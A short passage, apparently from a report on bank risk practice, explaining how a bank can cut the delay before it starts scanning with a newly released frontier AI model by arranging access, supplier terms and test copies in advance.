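The clock restarts when the next frontier model comes out. A bank can't do much about *L*, and cutting *r* too far means skipping tests, so *a* is the easiest to shorten. Before the model exists, the bank can apply for access, agree the terms with its suppliers and build the test copies. It can then start scanning the week the model comes out.
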